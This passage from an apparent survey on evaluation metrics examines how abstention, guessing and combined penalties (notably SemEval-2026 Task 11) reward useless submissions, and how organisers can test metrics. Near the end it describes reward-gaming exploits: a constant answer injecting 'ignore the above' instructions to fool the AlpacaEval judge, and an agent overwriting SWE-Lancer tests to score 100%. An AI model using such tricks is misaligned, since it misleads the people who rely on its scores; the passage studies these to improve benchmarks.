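| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 29.3 | −13.4 |

(The paper prints 38.0 for GPT-4o's correct given attempted. That must be a slip, since it is lower than the model's share of all questions, and the other columns give 38.6.)

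On correct given attempted, Claude 3 Opus narrowly beats GPT-4o, although GPT-4o answered far more questions correctly. The F-score reverses that order. It has a weakness in the other direction, which Wei and colleagues credit the computer scientist Adam Kalai with pointing out. Suppose a model is considering one more question, which it would get right with probability $q$. Answering raises the expected F-score whenever

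$$\frac{2(c + q)}{N + |A| + 1} > \frac{2c}{N + |A|}, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \frac{F}{2}$$

GPT-4o should therefore answer any question on which it has more than a 19% chance of being right. A worse model should answer at even lower chances. Wei and colleagues suggest instead deducting $p$ points for each wrong answer and giving none for a declined question. With $p$ = 9, a model gets a positive score only if it is right on more than 90% of its attempts, and none of the models they tested reached that level.

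Abstention was already a problem three years earlier in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), whose score has a fixed denominator. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite popular misconceptions. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" is truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans note that a model that gives this answer to every question is perfectly truthful by their definition; in the second formula, its $a$ is 1.

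TruthfulQA also measures informativeness and reports how many answers are both truthful and informative. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its truthful answers were uninformative. A human participant scored 94% and 87%. Changing the prompt considerably affected GPT-3's truthfulness but left the share of truthful and informative answers about the same, which suggests that the prompts mainly affected how often it avoided the question.

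Abstention also complicates the benchmark's best-known result, that larger models were less truthful. Larger models were more informative too, so some of the smaller models' advantage may have come from saying less. That can't explain all of it, because larger models still did worse on Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice version, where a model can't abstain.

More recent benchmarks deduct points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software to 36 models and told them to answer only if confident. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect, $p$ partly correct and $a$ abstentions (here a count), their index is

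$$\text{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

A model that declines every question scores 0, which would have placed it fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting answered more questions correctly, 39% against 36%, but its wrong answers lowered its score to about −10.

Jackson and colleagues list the silent model's rank as a limitation but add that the case is rare in practice. The model that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. A score of 0 is easy to defend for a model that neither helps nor misleads anyone, and its high rank reflects how often the other models were wrong on questions chosen to be hard. SimpleQA's writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI responses had got wrong. Under the same deduction, the silent model would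 have ranked first on SimpleQA, ahead of all eight models in the paper.

The benchmark's hallucination rate is easier to exploit. It divides the wrong answers by the questions the model did not get fully right, $i / (p + i + a)$. A model that declines every question gets 0%, the best possible rate. A model that gets 5,999 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%. The rate is useful for comparing models with similar accuracy, but a leaderboard sorted by it would rank the model that answered nothing first.

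### The incentive to guess

Making abstention worthless does not solve the problem, because a model then gains by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that this incentive is a main reason language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Under the most common grading scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that has no idea when someone's birthday is has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the right day, and it loses no points if it is wrong.

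Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on every benchmark that grades answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for a fair answer containing an error.

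The scoring rules for question answering differ in how sure a model should be before it answers:

| Score | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above | Score for declining everything |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all questions correct | 0 | 0 |
| Correct given attempted | the model's current score | undefined |
| F-score of the two | half the model's current F-score | 0 |
| Deduction of $p$ for each error | $p/(1+p)$ | 0 |
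| Truthfulness alone | never pays | 100% |

Only the deduction gives a threshold between the extremes that doesn't depend on how well the model is doing, and the organiser can set it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a chance $q$ of being right then expects

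$$q - (1 - q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. For $t$ = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point, as in *AA-Omniscience*, and for $t$ = 0.9 it is 9. (For $t$ = 0.75 the paper gives 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some examinations for people have long used such deductions, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

Any choice of $t$ is somewhat arbitrary, since how much harm an error does depends on who is asking and why. Stating the threshold at least lets a model adjust to it. If it stays hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on an undisclosed value. Kalai and colleagues also want the deduction added to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. They doubt that separate hallucination tests can do much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

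This argument assumes that models respond to what their graders reward, and training experiments support that assumption. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty. A model could maximize that reward alone by never answering a question it might get wrong. The trained model didn't go that far, but it went from rarely abstaining to declining 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge.

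The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the share of all questions it got right fell slightly, to about 18%. The training would therefore slightly lower its score on a leaderboard that counts correct answers and nearly double it on one that uses correct given attempted. If each error took off one point, the score would rise from roughly −55 to −9, still below the 0 that a model would get by declining every question.

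## Combined scores that favour uninformative predictions

A useless system can also score well even when it answers every item and every item counts toward the average. This happens when a ranking score reduces accuracy by a penalty for a fault that a system with no knowledge doesn't have. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a recent contest on logical reasoning, used such a score.

Systems in the contest read syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and decided whether the conclusion follows. For example, "All dogs have fur, some pets have fur, so some pets are dogs" is invalid even though its conclusion is true, while "All birds can swim, eagles are birds, so eagles can swim" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. Language models tend to accept believable arguments and reject unbelievable ones regardless of their logic, which is known as the content effect.

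The organisers wanted to penalise this tendency as well as count errors. SemEval's page for the task describes the tendency as an obstacle to using language models in critical applications. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, an earlier paper by some of the organisers (Valentino, Kim and colleagues), gives the same reason for addressing it. Accuracy alone can't show the problem, because a system that spreads its errors evenly can have the same accuracy as one that makes all of them on believable but invalid arguments. The second system is more dangerous because readers are least likely to notice those errors.

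### How the score works

The scoring script sorts the test items into four groups, valid or invalid ($V$ or $I$) and believable or unbelievable ($B$ or $U$), and computes the accuracy $A$ in each as a percentage. It then takes two averages:

$$\text{label gap} = \frac{|A_{VB} - A_{IB}| + |A_{VU} - A_{IU}|}{2}$$

$$\text{belief gap} = \frac{|A_{VB} - A_{VU}| + |A_{IB} - A_{IU}|}{2}$$

The label gap is large for a system that prefers one answer, and the belief gap for one that does better on believable arguments than on unbelievable ones, or the reverse. The content effect (CE) is the average of the two gaps, and the ranking score is

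$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Acc}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

SemEval's page describes the ranking more loosely, as the ratio of accuracy to CE. A literal ratio would divide by zero for a perfect system. The logarithm avoids that but makes the penalty steepest where CE is smallest. A rise in CE from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 41%, while a rise from 20 to 21 lowers it by about 1%.

### How much CE an unbiased system has

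The score treats any CE above zero as bias. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a system's CE could be due to chance. They had entered the contest and noticed that near-perfect systems got surprisingly low scores.

They considered an unbiased system, which gets each item right with the same probability $a$ whatever its group. With $N$ items per group, the measured accuracy of a group has a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$. The difference between two groups varies $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, and the average size of a bell-shaped variable centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Multiplying these together gives

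$$E[\text{CE}] \approx 200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

CE averages four such differences, so its expected value is the same. The English test set had 191 items, or about 48 per group. An unbiased system with 98% accuracy therefore has an expected CE of about 2.3, which cuts its score to about 45.

Kartáč and colleagues also simulated many unbiased systems and compared them with the entries in the English subtask, whose leaderboard had 35 places. Only four submissions had a CE above the 95th percentile for unbiased systems of the same accuracy. CE, which largely determined the ranking, was therefore mostly indistinguishable from noise. The other submissions may still have been biased, because groups of 48 are too small to reveal a modest bias.

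Their results show how erratic the ranking could be. In the English subtask, their system had an accuracy of 95.29% and a CE of 3.21, slightly less than an unbiased system would average. It scored 39.08 and came 19th. In the hardest subtask, which added other languages and irrelevant premises, its accuracy fell to 84.90%, but its CE happened to be only 1.37, so it scored 45.20 and came fourth of 15.

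### One wrong answer and four

A single error can cost a near-perfect system almost half its score. The next table is calculated for a balanced test with four groups of 48:

| Wrong answers | Accuracy | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One | 99.48 | 1.04 | 58.05 |
| One in each of three groups | 98.44 | 1.04 | 57.44 |
| One in each of four groups | 97.92 | 0 | 97.92 |

Kartáč and colleagues found that even with 1,000 test items, flipping one answer of a perfect system lowers its score by more than 15 points.

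On the real leaderboard, too, some less accurate entries rank above more accurate ones. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo et al., 2026) reproduces the upper rows. In the English subtask, the 12th-placed entry had four wrong answers out of 191 (97.91% accuracy) and scored 95.81. The next two entries each had one wrong answer and scored 57.68. The 12th-placed entry's CE of 0.02 is consistent with one error in each of four groups, three of 48 items and one of 47. In the multilingual subtask, an entry with eight errors scored 82.59 and ranked directly above one with seven errors, which scored 56.97.

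A correct answer can lower the score, which therefore lacks the property Opitz calls monotonicity. Some of the deciding answers may also have been debatable. Kartáč and colleagues attributed six of their ten errors on the English test set to differences between Aristotelian and modern logic, and considered only four clear mistakes.

### What trivial strategies score

CE measures whether a system is equally accurate in all four groups, not whether it is accurate in any of them. These figures are also calculated for four groups of 48 and are not contest results:

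| Strategy | Accuracy | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Valid" if believable, otherwise "invalid" | 50 | 100 | 8.9 |
| Always "valid" | 50 | 50 | 10.1 |
| Toss a coin for each item (average) | 50 | 8.1 | about 16 |
| "Valid" for a random half of the believable items and a random half of the unbelievable ones (average) | 50 | 2.9 | about 25 |
| Exactly half right in every group | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The penalty works against the first two strategies. Judging by believability alone is a pure content effect, and it gets the lowest score. The label gap penalises "always valid", whose belief gap is zero.

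The other three rows are guesses. A system that is exactly half right in every group has a CE of zero, so its score is its accuracy, 50. That is higher than Kartáč and colleagues' 39.08 and the 44.86 in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose system was right on 96.34% of the items.

Coin tosses would beat 39.08 only about once in 1,300 attempts, almost always by getting the same number right in all four groups. A team that can tell which arguments are believable can do much better without knowing any logic. Suppose it answers "valid" for exactly 48 of the 96 believable items, chosen at random. If $j$ of those 48 are valid, the other 48 − $j$ are invalid items that it got wrong, which leaves $j$ invalid items that it got right. The valid and invalid groups then have $j$ correct answers each, so the label gap is zero. If the team answers the unbelievable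 items the same way, CE is zero whenever it gets the same number right in both halves. This happens about once in nine attempts, so a team that could keep the best of six submissions would have a better than even chance of a zero CE. The organisers withheld the believability labels for the test items, but a language model could probably guess most of them.

However, if one English group had 47 items, as the scores suggest, no system could be exactly half right in every group. The closest result would have a CE of 0.53 and a score of about 35, just below Kartáč and colleagues' system. Coin flips would then score above 39.08 only about once in 13,000 attempts. In the multilingual subtask, the published scores fit groups of 46, 48, 48 and 50 items, which are all even, so a system that was right on exactly half of each group could score 50. Kartáč and colleagues' system came eighth of 13 in that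 subtask, with an accuracy of 93.75% and a score of 31.45.

None of the leaderboard rows that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce belongs to a guesser, since the lowest accuracy among them is 84.9%. But for the English and multilingual subtasks, the lowest score they reproduce is about 57, so a lucky guesser with a score of 50 would rank below the rows shown.

### Weak systems that outscored better ones

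Even without a lucky guesser, the score sometimes favoured the weaker of two real systems. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small language models on syllogisms written in ordinary English, in various logical notations, or in both, and scored them on the official English test set:

| Model's input | Accuracy | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 66.49 | 3.50 | 26.54 |
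| English and the notation CLIF | 89.00 | 13.85 | 24.06 |
| The notation TFL+ | 59.16 | 5.89 | 20.18 |
| The notation CLINGO | 67.53 | 23.95 | 16.01 |

The first model got a third of the answers wrong and still scored higher than the 89% model, which got a ninth wrong. The random-halves strategy would also beat the 89% model on average. Abi Akl and colleagues conclude that more abstract notations such as TFL+ reduce the content effect but also lower accuracy. A simpler explanation for the TFL+ model's result is that it was close to guessing, since answering by coin flip gives a CE of about 8.

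A high CE can also have little to do with content. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) tested a pipeline in which a language model extracts the structure of a syllogism and the Z3 logic solver checks it. The solver receives only the structure, but the language model often extracted it incorrectly, and the pipeline rejected about half of the valid syllogisms. Its accuracy was about 51% and 54% on the two valid groups, against 98% and 97% on the invalid ones. Believability made little difference to accuracy, but the gap between valid and invalid syllogisms was about 45 points, so CE came to 26.28. The pipeline was right 74.7% of the time, but its combined score was 17.39, barely higher than coin flipping would get.

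### Building systems around a noisy penalty

Teams used the combined score both to design their systems and to report results. Akinfaderin and Diallo chose the members of a five-part ensemble by their combined scores on 200 training items. They then found that using Z3 to settle 3–2 votes raised the score from 39.12 to 41.88. The 2.76 gain is less than half the standard deviation across the five test portions, which is about 6. Both versions ran on the same portions, so some of that variation cancels out, but the gain is still weak evidence that Z3 helps.

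*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty modelled on CE to training. It penalises differences between the groups' average confidence scores, so a model that gave every item the same confidence would receive no penalty. The team kept the penalty at zero for the first round of training and then raised it gradually, so that the model would learn some logic first. Their finished systems had perfect scores in three of the four subtasks, so a CE-like penalty doesn't have to produce a useless system.

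Shaikh and colleagues' comparisons between versions are harder to trust. In the English subtask with irrelevant premises, the base-sized model scored 45.99 without the penalty and 40.13 with it. The accuracies, 98.95% and 98.42%, differ by one answer out of 190, but the researchers took the lower score as a sign that overly aggressive optimisation can hurt performance.

### A minimum accuracy or an interval for CE

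A minimum accuracy, like the minimum pitch correlation in the VoicePrivacy contest, would remove entries that guess at random. On 192 items, random guessing reaches 60% only about once in 400 attempts, so a 60% threshold would exclude nearly all of them, along with "always valid". But the entry with four errors would still finish above the two with one error each, and the 66.49% model would still outscore the 89% model.

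A confidence interval for CE would deal with the near-perfect systems. Kartáč and colleagues computed one by resampling the test items. For their English system it ran from 2.5 to 10.9, and the interval for the combined score ran from 26.9 to 43.0, so small differences in score around the middle of the leaderboard meant very little. However, resampling adds noise, and CE counts noise in either direction as bias. In the hardest subtask, the interval for their score ended at 42.1, below the 45.20 they had received. Checking whether an interval for CE includes zero would therefore make unbiased systems look biased. It is safer to compare a system's CE with the CE of simulated unbiased systems of the same accuracy.

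If organisers penalised only a CE that was significant by that comparison, all but four of the English entries would be ranked by accuracy alone. The systems with one error would then finish above the one with four. But most coin-tossers would also avoid the penalty, and their scores would rise from about 16 to about 50. The Z3 pipeline was right three quarters of the time, but its CE would still be significant, so it would stay at 17, far below a coin. Organisers who made the penalty more lenient would therefore also need to set a minimum accuracy, which would disqualify the coin but still not give the pipeline a sensible score.

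## Testing a metric with trivial submissions

An organiser can find most of the faults described so far before a contest opens. To do this, the organiser runs the scoring script on a few files of deliberately useless predictions, comparing them with the gold labels. If a useless file gets a good score, the metric has a fault, and the kind of predictions in the file shows where to look for it.

### Seven files to score before launch

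| Submission | A sound metric returns | A wrong value reveals |
|---|---|---|
| All negatives | No more than guessing gets, if the test set has positives | A fallback value that is too high, or a score dominated by true negatives |
| All positives | Well below what a useful system gets | False alarms that cost too little |
| One grade for every item | The same low score whatever the grade is | A bad fallback for undefined correlations, or bad handling of ties |
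| Random grades | The chance level, on average | A penalty that guessing avoids |
| Two positives only | Less than a system that finds them all | A score limited to the items a system marks |
| A good system without its worst correct detections | No more than the complete file | A score limited to marked items, or undefined values left out of an average |
| An empty file | An error message and no score | Missing predictions that the script skips or counts as negatives |

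It also helps to submit the gold labels, which must get the highest possible score. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend an equivalent for AI agents, an automatic solver that completes every task. Such tests catch faults that make scores too low, which useless submissions can't reveal. OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, had such faults in its browser section. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks there, and a leading agent scored 28 percentage points too low.

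The next table shows the test results for the ten messages from the earlier example, six of which are abusive. The script returns 0 when the correlation is undefined. System A finds all six abusive messages but puts three pairs of neighbours in the wrong order when it grades them.

| Submission | ρ over predicted positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| System A, complete | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| All negatives | 0 | 0 |
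| All positives, one grade | 0 | 0.75 |
| A's six messages, one grade | 0 | 1.00 |
| Five random messages, random grades (average) | 0 | 0.55 |
| The mildest and the worst abusive message | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A with one message from each swapped pair removed | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The correlation passes the tests most people would think of first. A submission scores 0 if it marks nothing, gives every message the same grade, or guesses at random. Only the two files that leave out abusive messages expose the fault. A participant in the Algonauts contest ran a similar test by accident, with a damaged file that outscored the complete one.

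F1 handles those two files correctly, but it does not use the grades. It also gives 0.75 to a system that marks every message as abusive, because most of these messages are abusive.

The ordinary test set may not trigger every fault in a metric. In Mu-SHROOM, for instance, the constant baselines gained from the fallback value in Czech but not in English. An organiser should also score the trivial submissions on altered test sets, such as one with no positives, one with a single positive and one in which all gold grades are equal.

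### Two property checks

Useless files test a metric only at its extremes. Property checks start from realistic predictions and change a few of them:

- Turning a missed positive into a correct detection must not lower the score.
- Deleting correct detections must not raise it.

The deletion check applies only to correct detections, because removing a false alarm corrects an error and should raise the score. If a benchmark deducts points for wrong answers, withdrawing a wrong answer should also raise the score.

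Changing one prediction at a time may not be enough to expose a flaw in the metric. Removing any one or two of A's messages lowers its ρ, so an organiser who stopped there would conclude that the metric was sound. A can get a perfect score only when three messages are removed.

From some starting points, a single change is enough to reveal the fault. Suppose a system has found only three abusive messages, one from each of A's swapped pairs, and has a ρ of 1.00. If it finds a fourth and grades it as A did, ρ drops to 0.80.

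A large test set has too many combinations of detections to try deleting each one. An organiser can instead take several systems of different quality and delete random groups of detections, varying the group size, and then delete the detections with the largest grading errors. Some metrics fail with much less testing. In the syllogism contest, for example, correcting a single error could lower a system's score.

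### Chance thresholds

A single random file is a poor test because it may score high or low by luck. An organiser can instead score several thousand random files with the real script and use the 95th percentile of their scores as a chance threshold, as Science Prediction Universe does. With its 4,000 files, the threshold falls between about the 94.3rd and 95.7th percentiles of the scores of all possible random files.

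If every system had to grade the same six abusive messages, the threshold for ρ would be 0.77, and A's 0.83 would pass.

The random files should resemble real ones. A good way to make them is to shuffle one system's predictions among the items, which preserves how many it marks and how often it uses each grade. The threshold also has to allow for repeated attempts. If a leaderboard shows each team's best of ten submissions, a team that guesses has a 40% chance of beating the 95th percentile at least once. For $k$ independent attempts, the organiser needs the percentile

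$$100 \times 0.95^{1/k}$$

which is 99.5 for ten.

Testing a metric with random submissions can still miss the highest-scoring trivial strategy. When a system marks five of the ten messages at random, the 95th percentile of F1 is 0.73. Marking all ten scores 0.75, so a system that gives every message the same answer would pass as better than chance.

### Baselines from a formula

For fixed strategies like this one, an organiser can often calculate the score directly from the class shares. If a share $\pi$ of the items is positive, a system that marks everything has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

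$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

Marking everything positive gives an F1 of 0.04 for Finley's tornadoes and 0.75 for the ten messages. An F1 of 0.6 would be impressive for the tornadoes, but for the messages it would be worse than marking everything positive.

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) shows what can go wrong without such a calculation. It describes a system that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. The project accepted any model that found at least 95% of the critical messages. One model passed with 97.5%, but also labelled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent messages as critical.

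Bayizere compared it with a strategy that merges the two classes and calls all of their messages critical. That strategy finds every critical message, and its precision depends only on the size of the two classes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_{\text{critical}}}{n_{\text{critical}} + n_{\text{urgent}}} = \frac{8{,}962}{16{,}755} = 0.5349$$

The accepted model had a precision of 0.5337, slightly below this. Its figures are consistent with a model that kept routine messages out of the critical class but could hardly tell critical messages from urgent ones. The same acceptance rule had rejected a model that still recognised all three classes.

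The project already had an automatic check for this kind of failure, which raised a warning if recall was at least 0.9 and precision was below 0.5. The merging strategy had a precision of 0.5337, so the check raised no warning. A fixed limit can't work here because the strategy's precision changes with the mix of classes in each test set.

Bayizere's new rule adds two conditions. Precision on critical messages must exceed the merging strategy's by 0.10, a margin Bayizere calls a placeholder. The average F1 of the three classes must also exceed 2/3, because a model that never predicts one class can't average more than (1 + 1 + 0)/3. The second condition is weak because a model with an average of 0.672 could have an F1 of 0.016 in its worst class.

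The formula is exact for this test set, but the set's 17,942 rows are variations on only nine sentences, so the results are almost no evidence of how either model would do on new patients. Such repetition also makes a chance threshold far too low if an organiser guesses separately for each row, because the random scores then barely vary. The guesses should vary by source sentence instead.

### Removing and adding labels at random

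The best evidence that simple checks can sort good metrics from bad ones comes from research on how neural networks work internally. Researchers often describe a neuron with a short text, such as "pets". They test the description by labeling the inputs that show a pet and comparing those labels with the inputs that activate the neuron. The neuron's activity is the gold label, and the description is the prediction.

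In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two tests on 18 metrics for this comparison. Both tests start with the labels of a correct description. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, and the extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are about twice as many. Either change makes the description worse, so the score should fall.

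They scaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted any fall of more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated ones. Only five passed: F1, intersection over union, Pearson's correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. The table gives some of the results for real neurons:

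| Metric | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Spearman's ρ | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Pearson's correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Pearson's correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Accuracy and Spearman's ρ did badly because most inputs neither show the concept nor activate the neuron, and those inputs largely determine the score. An organiser who scores every item and counts "no" as zero could have the same problem when positives are rare.

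The last two rows use the same formula on different inputs. In the top-and-random sample, which earlier researchers had used to save money, half of the inputs strongly activate the neuron. This is close to filtering by gold positives, and it hides the same errors because the sample leaves out most of the false alarms. A metric can therefore pass the test on the full data and fail it on a subset.

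Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether the tests predict how useful a metric is. On neurons with known functions, they measured how well each metric scored correct descriptions above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson's correlation got 0.88 on the full data and 0.66 on the top-and-random sample, and Spearman's ρ got 0.09. Precision got 0.80, almost the same as F1's 0.81, even though it had failed the missing-labels test. A metric with a known bias can therefore still work well when nobody is trying to exploit it. The researchers call their tests necessary but not sufficient.

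### Agents that do nothing

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests a language model as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. It scores the model by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and for these requests the correct result is an unchanged database.

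An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks. This is another form of the problem with a fallback of 1, because the do-nothing score is the share of tasks that call for no action. The benchmark's designers could have calculated that share before running any model.

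An agent can also pass a few tasks by reciting the entire database, which is the equivalent of marking everything. It passes because the script for those tasks only checks whether the reply contains a certain piece of text. Reciting the database adds 2 percentage points to the do-nothing score on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the shop tasks. In WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, the correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and the language model that grades the replies accepts an empty one.

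### Constant answers that deceive a judge

A metric that passes the constant test with an ordinary constant may still fail it with another. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, a language model compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers and picks the better one each time. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" that give the same answer to every instruction. Plain constants, including one that claimed to meet every grading criterion, won less than 1% of the comparisons, so an organiser who tried only these would have concluded that the leaderboard passed the test.

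Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant response that imitated the format in which the judge receives answers. It included an instruction to ignore the answers above, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. The judge treated this as the real comparison and, because the two answers were identical, chose the first, which carried the null model's label.

A submission that gave the same response to every instruction had a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8%. Adding a string of characters found by random search raised the rate to 86.5%. The best verified system on the leaderboard had 57.5%. The researchers tuned the string on other, public instructions, so they didn't need to see the test instructions.

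More recent judges are still easy to influence, even with much simpler methods. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested metrics that compare a text with a reference text, using peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They changed the texts being scored in two ways. Degradations, such as deleting every other sentence, remove information and should lower the score. Manipulations, such as appending empty filler or exaggerating every claim, add no information and should not raise the score.

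| Metric | Degradations missed, of 37 | Manipulations rewarded, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 10 | 26 |
| TVD-MI, whole text | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI, statement by statement | 3 | 0 |

TVD-MI also uses a language model, but it has the model judge whether a text matches its own reference, then subtracts the model's answer for an unrelated reference. Filler that would suit any text therefore doesn't raise the score. The resistance to manipulation comes from the metric's design, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a direct judge but not when Xu and colleagues used it inside TVD-MI.

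The last column can mislead on its own, because a metric that gave every text the same score would never reward a manipulation but would miss all 37 degradations. Whole-text TVD-MI has some of this insensitivity, which readers can see only by comparing the two columns. The statement-by-statement version does well in both, though the same researchers designed the metric and chose the tests. On all four datasets with human ratings, it agreed less with those ratings than the best judge did, and on two its correlation was less than half the judge's. An organiser who looked only at agreement with people would choose a judge that rewards exaggeration.

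### What the tests miss

A metric can pass all of these tests and still reward a mixed strategy, in which a system does the task on some items and gives a fixed answer on the rest. Suppose a contest has 100 conversations, 20 of which contain no abuse. It averages the F1 scores of the conversations, with a fallback of 1 when a conversation contains no abuse and the system marks none.

A submission that marks no messages scores 0.20. One that marks every message scores about 0.15 if a tenth of the messages in the other 80 conversations are abusive. Marking another abusive message never lowers the score, so the metric looks sound on these tests.

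Now take a real system that is confident about 70 of the conversations and unsure about 30:

| Conversations | Points if the system marks what it suspects | Points if it leaves all unsure ones blank |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, 5 clean | 5 | 5 |
| Confident, 65 abusive, average F1 of 0.60 | 39 | 39 |
| Unsure, 15 clean | 0 | 15 |
| Unsure, 15 abusive, average F1 of 0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| Average over 100 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

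The team raises its score by ignoring 15 abusive conversations. This loses correct detections, which lowers the score by 3 points, but it also removes false alarms, which raises the score by 15. The property checks don't catch the strategy because each change, taken separately, affects the score as it should.

Organisers have to search for such strategies. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are fixed and call for tests in which an adversary looks for new ways to raise the score. An organiser can run a small version of such a test by tuning a baseline system to the metric, as a competing team would, and checking what the tuned system has stopped doing. In this example, its recall would have dropped.

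The tests can also be faulty. Bayizere wrote a function to report any model that gave every input the same label. The function looked for the results under the wrong name and found nothing, so it would have cleared every model, including any it was meant to catch. Before trusting a test, an organiser should run it on a metric or model with a known fault and confirm that it reports the fault.

### Publishing the scoring code

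Participants will look for weaknesses too, and more thoroughly if they have the code. A formula alone is often not enough, because fallback values and the handling of missing predictions may appear only in the script. The AXOLOTL exchange about fallback values was possible because a participant knew exactly how the script treated unusual cases.

In a 2017 survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues with 167 usable responses, 85% strongly agreed that organisers should state the metrics when they announce a task. Some respondents wanted the evaluation procedure released so they could run their own tests and check the format of their files, while others warned that releasing it could encourage over-fitting. That worry is reasonable, since 66% of those who had taken part in a shared task tended to tune their systems to the metric rather than to real-world use.

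Published code makes some exploits easier. The null model's answer worked because it imitated the judge's format, which was public. But keeping code secret gives limited protection when teams can see their scores. The Algonauts participant found and reported the fault without seeing the code, and a team that wanted to win could have exploited it without reporting it.

Publishing the script therefore seems the better choice, provided it happens early. If organisers release it with the development data and the scores of the trivial submissions, participants can report faults while there is still time to fix them. Later repairs are awkward, as the AXOLOTL organisers found, and several survey respondents complained about organisers who changed the metric mid-task.

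Letting people read the code is also different from letting a system alter it. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite them without the password. By substituting tests that always pass, the agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. They recommend publishing both the data and the scoring code while isolating the agent from the answers. The problem was still widespread in April 2026, when Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an agent built to find exploits had scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a task.

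## Redesigning the metric

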